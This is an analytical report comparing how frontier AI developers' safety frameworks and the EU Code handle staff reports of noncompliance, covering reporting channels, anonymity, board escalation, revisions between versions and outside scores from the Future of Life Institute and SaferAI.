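California's SB 53 gives staff at large developers minimum protections that no framework can remove, so a framework's clause matters mostly for what it adds to them. The table compares the latest published version of each framework, and the final EU Code, on the nine features. "Framework" means the company covers the feature in the framework itself. "Policy" means the company covers it only in a separate published document, such as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy or a general code of conduct. "Example" means the EU Code mentions the feature only as a possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

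| Feature | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Meta 2 (April 2026) | Microsoft (February 2026) | xAI (June 2026) | EU Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Framework | Framework | Policy | Framework | Framework | Not stated | Example |
| What they may report | Framework | Framework | Policy | Framework | Framework | Not stated | Example |
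| Recipient | Framework | Policy | Policy | Framework | Framework (channels only) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anonymity | Framework | Policy | Not stated | Framework (planned) | Framework | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bypass route | Framework | Policy (misconduct only) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to investigate | Framework | Framework | Not stated | Policy | Not stated | Not stated | Example |
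| Reporting to the board | Framework | Policy (optional) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disclosure to the public | Framework (optional) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Protection from retaliation | Framework | Policy | Policy | Framework (planned) | Framework | Not stated | Example |

The table covers only public policies on reporting noncompliance. xAI's column is empty because the "employee escalation" its framework mentions is for incidents, not noncompliance. Meta's entry for investigation comes from its published Code of Conduct, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, describes how the company investigates concerns in general.

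Five of the six companies have published something on who may report, what they may report, where reports go and protection from retaliation. Four offer or plan anonymity. Three cover investigation, two cover the bypass route and the board, and only Anthropic mentions telling the public, which it says it "may" do.

The common features are easy for a company to adopt, because any large employer with a complaints hotline already has them. The rare ones limit management's control. A bypass route takes a case away from an executive. A duty to tell the board lets directors ask why management rejected a report, and public disclosure would let outsiders ask too.

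It also matters where a company puts the promise, because Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its framework and OpenAI's does not.

### Firm and loose wording

Anthropic uses "will" for every part of its clause except public notice. OpenAI commits to investigating potential noncompliance, but only "appropriately". Meta also uses "will" throughout, but about a protocol it was still writing. Meta wrote that this protocol "will include plans to provide" updates to people who report, which is weaker than committing to provide them.

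Microsoft's wording is looser: employees "are encouraged to report". xAI writes only that it "may" use reporting channels. Signatories to the EU Code "will promote" a healthy risk culture, but staff reports appear only among the Code's examples.

Other parts of the frameworks are loosely worded too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

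### One case under seven texts

Suppose a researcher learns that a team skipped a required evaluation of a new model, and that the executive in charge knew this and approved the release anyway. The table shows what would happen next, based only on the published texts. In California, SB 53 would add an anonymous channel for covered staff and a quarterly report to directors, even at a company whose framework offers neither.

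| Text | Who would receive the report | Could it be anonymous? | Could the executive block it? | Would the board learn of it? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A senior leader whom the researcher chooses, and a director if the executive is the RSO | Yes, through the third-party tool | Hardly, if the executive is the RSO; less clear if it is the chief executive | Yes, in the next quarterly update | Only if Anthropic gives notice or covers the lapse in a Risk Report |
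| OpenAI | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Possibly, since a safety review has no conflict check | Only if Compliance escalates it | No provision |
| Google DeepMind | A manager, human resources or Google's ethics staff | No published promise | Unclear | No provision | No provision |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the internal governance function | Yes, once the protocol exists | Could not hide it from the governance function, but could influence the response | No provision | Only if it changes a published risk assessment |
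| Microsoft | Internal channels, such as the Integrity Portal | Yes | Unclear | No provision beyond general oversight | No provision |
| xAI | Nobody named in the framework | No promise | Unclear | No provision | No provision |
| EU Code | Left to the company; the AI Office has a separate tool | Yes, through the AI Office's tool | Not if the report goes to the AI Office | No provision | No provision |

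The researcher would first have to show that the evaluation was required. Meta writes that it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, so an executive could argue that the team had chosen other tests. Anthropic no longer prescribes particular tests in advance either, but it must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. Failing to publish the analysis would be a clear breach, but leaving out one test might not be. OpenAI's and Microsoft's clauses are more useful to the researcher because they also cover concerns about implementation.

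At Anthropic, only a report about the RSO must go to a director. The board would hear of a report about the chief executive in the quarterly update.

When Anthropic justifies a release mainly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, it requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. If the missing evaluation made that report misleading, the director who received the complaint would be one of the people who had approved it. This could help the researcher, since a director misled by management has reason to be angry, but the director would also have their own approval to defend.

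At Meta, both the accused executive and the governance function would get the report, so the executive could not simply bury it. Meta also requires a risk review before every launch, in which reviewers verify that safeguards are in place. If those reviewers had approved the model, the governance function could ask them why, and they might be better witnesses than the executive.

At OpenAI, the report would lead to a formal investigation only if Compliance classified it as misconduct. Otherwise, an executive who knew about the missing test and had authority to release the model might pass the review.

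Google and Microsoft would probably handle the report outside the AI organization, so the executive would have less control over it. But someone would still have to act on a finding in the researcher's favor. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

xAI's researcher would have to find the company's private policy. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its human resources department oversaw whistleblowing and that it had none of the listed ways of getting technical expertise for an investigation. If that is still so, human resources would have to decide without expert help whether the missing evaluation mattered.

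None of the seven texts entitles the public to an account of the case. A researcher who left the company might give one, depending on the terms of departure. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, but not reports inside the company or to regulators.

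### What changed between versions

The next table sorts the revisions to each text's provisions on staff reports. It leaves out changes to separate reporting policies.

| Text | Added | Reworded | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A working process (October 2024); a choice of recipients and quarterly updates on all reports (February 2026) | Protection from retaliation, now promised directly; the duty to investigate, now limited to reports received (both February 2026) | Periodic public information; a pathway for wider concerns (both February 2026) |
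| OpenAI | The whole clause (April 2025) | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | None |
| Meta | A promised protocol (April 2026) | None | None |
| Microsoft | A mention of training on speaking up (February 2026) | "Have the ability to report" became "are encouraged to report" (February 2026) | None |
| xAI | None | "Noncompliance" became "nonadherence" (August 2025); "will allow" became "allow" (December 2025) | Both reporting routes (June 2026) |
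| EU Code, across drafts | A list of the Whistleblower Directive's duties (December 2024) | The promise not to retaliate, which became an example (July 2025) | The commitment to have reporting channels (March 2025); notice of the AI Office mailbox (July 2025) |

Anthropic's clause was the fullest before the deletions and still is, so comparing companies by how much they deleted would be unfair to it. Both companies that dropped something did so in 2026, after SB 53 began requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel. The law does not replace what Anthropic dropped, because it does not require the company to make information public or to provide a pathway for concerns that fall short of a violation or a serious danger.

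Readers would have had trouble finding most of these changes. Of the five companies that changed their clauses, only Meta mentioned the change in a change log. Stelling and colleagues wrote that some commitments in frameworks generally had weakened without clear justification, and that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### What outside assessments found

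The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gives zero where it finds no information. It took most of the items from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and added some specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the scores for five groups of items, so each of the four AI items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels.

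The table sets the Future of Life Institute's 2025 scores beside those in its summer 2026 index. The institute does not score Microsoft.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage (8) | 7, then 8 | 8, then 8 | 7, then 6 | 7, then 7 | 3, then 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7, then 7 | 7, then 7 | 6, then 8 | 2, then 6 | 1, then 1 |
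| Investigation (5) | 1, then 3 | 2, then 6 | 3, then 5 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 |
| AI safety (4) | 9, then 10 | 7, then 6 | 9, then 9 | 0, then 8 | 0, then 0 |
| Overall | 4.7, then 5.7 | 4.8, then 5.4 | 4.9, then 5.6 | 2.2, then 4.7 | 1.0, then 1.0 |

In both the scores and the nine-feature comparison, companies do well on channels and protection and badly on what happens after a report arrives. Every company scored zero in both years for tracking how well its system works, using figures such as the share of anonymous reports or the rate of retaliation. No company in the comparison promises to publish such figures. xAI comes last in both the scores and the comparison.

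Google DeepMind's framework has no reporting clause, but the company scored slightly higher than OpenAI. The institute counts survey answers as evidence, and most of its information about Google's policy comes from them. Google scored only 2 for how accessible the policy is.

Some scores seem inconsistent with the published texts. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although Anthropic's framework requires that at least one director receive any report about the RSO. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which OpenAI's Integrity Line provides.

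OpenAI's scores of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months were also too generous, because it promises those deadlines only for misconduct reports. Without those two scores, its overall score would fall from 5.4 to about 4.6, roughly level with Meta's.

Small changes in score between years may mean little. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its overall score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Its score for confidentiality went from 2 to 8, and for anonymous two-way reporting from 10 to 0. The institute probably judged similar evidence differently. Anthropic's one-point gain is only a little larger than Google's 0.7.

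Meta's rise of 2.5 points is too big to explain that way, but 1.5 points of it came from the AI safety items. The institute gave Meta full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its framework, although Meta said in its survey answer that its protocol for such reports was still in development.

In January 2026, AIWI, which supported the institute's research on these policies, called OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company. The institute ranked it third. Their assessments differ partly because AIWI judged a published document, while the institute also credited Google for answers about a policy that the public cannot read.

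The whistleblowing scores are a small part of the summer 2026 index. Seven outside experts gave nine companies a letter grade in each of six domains, based on 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3, and decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B in that domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

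In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve entire frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance, the part most relevant to staff reports, had the widest gap, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the best practices combined. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic, with its RSO, scored 75% on that criterion, and no other company scored more than 25%.

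A company could write a much stronger reporting clause than any now in force by combining Anthropic's bypass route and board updates with OpenAI's coverage of implementation and duty to investigate breaches however they come to light. The clause would still lack a firm promise of public disclosure, because no company makes one.

Since the study was done, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all revised their frameworks, and only OpenAI's is unchanged. The study is also not fully independent of the index, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's domain on safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first, but this is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would give.

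### Do the scores reward text or working channels?

A company could publish an excellent policy, score well, and then ignore the reports or punish the people who make them. Both groups of assessors partly accept this objection. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

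Anthropic's scores, for example, rose from 0 to 10 for the accessibility of its policy and from 0 to 10 for having an outside company run a reporting channel. These two items account for about half of its overall gain. But an Anthropic employee described an outside platform in 2024, so the company probably had the channel for more than a year before it earned the points.

Meta has the opposite mismatch, a decent score alongside poor conduct. It scored 4.7 for its policy while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but a Meta researcher deciding whether to report a skipped test would surely know about it.

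The institute has a separate indicator for each company's track record, and its reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. This partly answers the objection, and it helps explain why Meta's governance grade is only a D+.

The evidence for the track records is uneven, though, and comes mostly from disputes that reached the press or a court. One of the Google cases concerned a sales employee in London who had reported a manager's sexual boasting, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. OpenAI's entry includes an executive who had opposed an erotica feature. The company says it fired the executive for sexual discrimination. Neither case involves a safety framework or shows what would happen to an engineer who reported a missing evaluation.

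A lack of known cases is hard to interpret too. The institute knew of no whistleblower or retaliation case at Anthropic since summer 2025, which could mean that the channel works or that no test of it has become public. The reviewers faced the same problem with DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no public policies and no reported incidents. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others considered the lack of incidents informative.

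The objection therefore holds for high scores, which show little more than that a company has written a good text. It is weaker for low scores, because an employee who finds no recipient for reports, no promise of anonymity and no protection has less reason to report, however well-meaning the managers are. Published text also gives staff something to quote when a manager breaks it.

Staff surveys could provide better evidence. The institute's description of good practice includes an anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the previous 24 months. None of its entries on the nine companies' track records cites such a survey. The EU Code's examples include a similar test, so the AI Office could ask signatories for survey results even if they never publish them.
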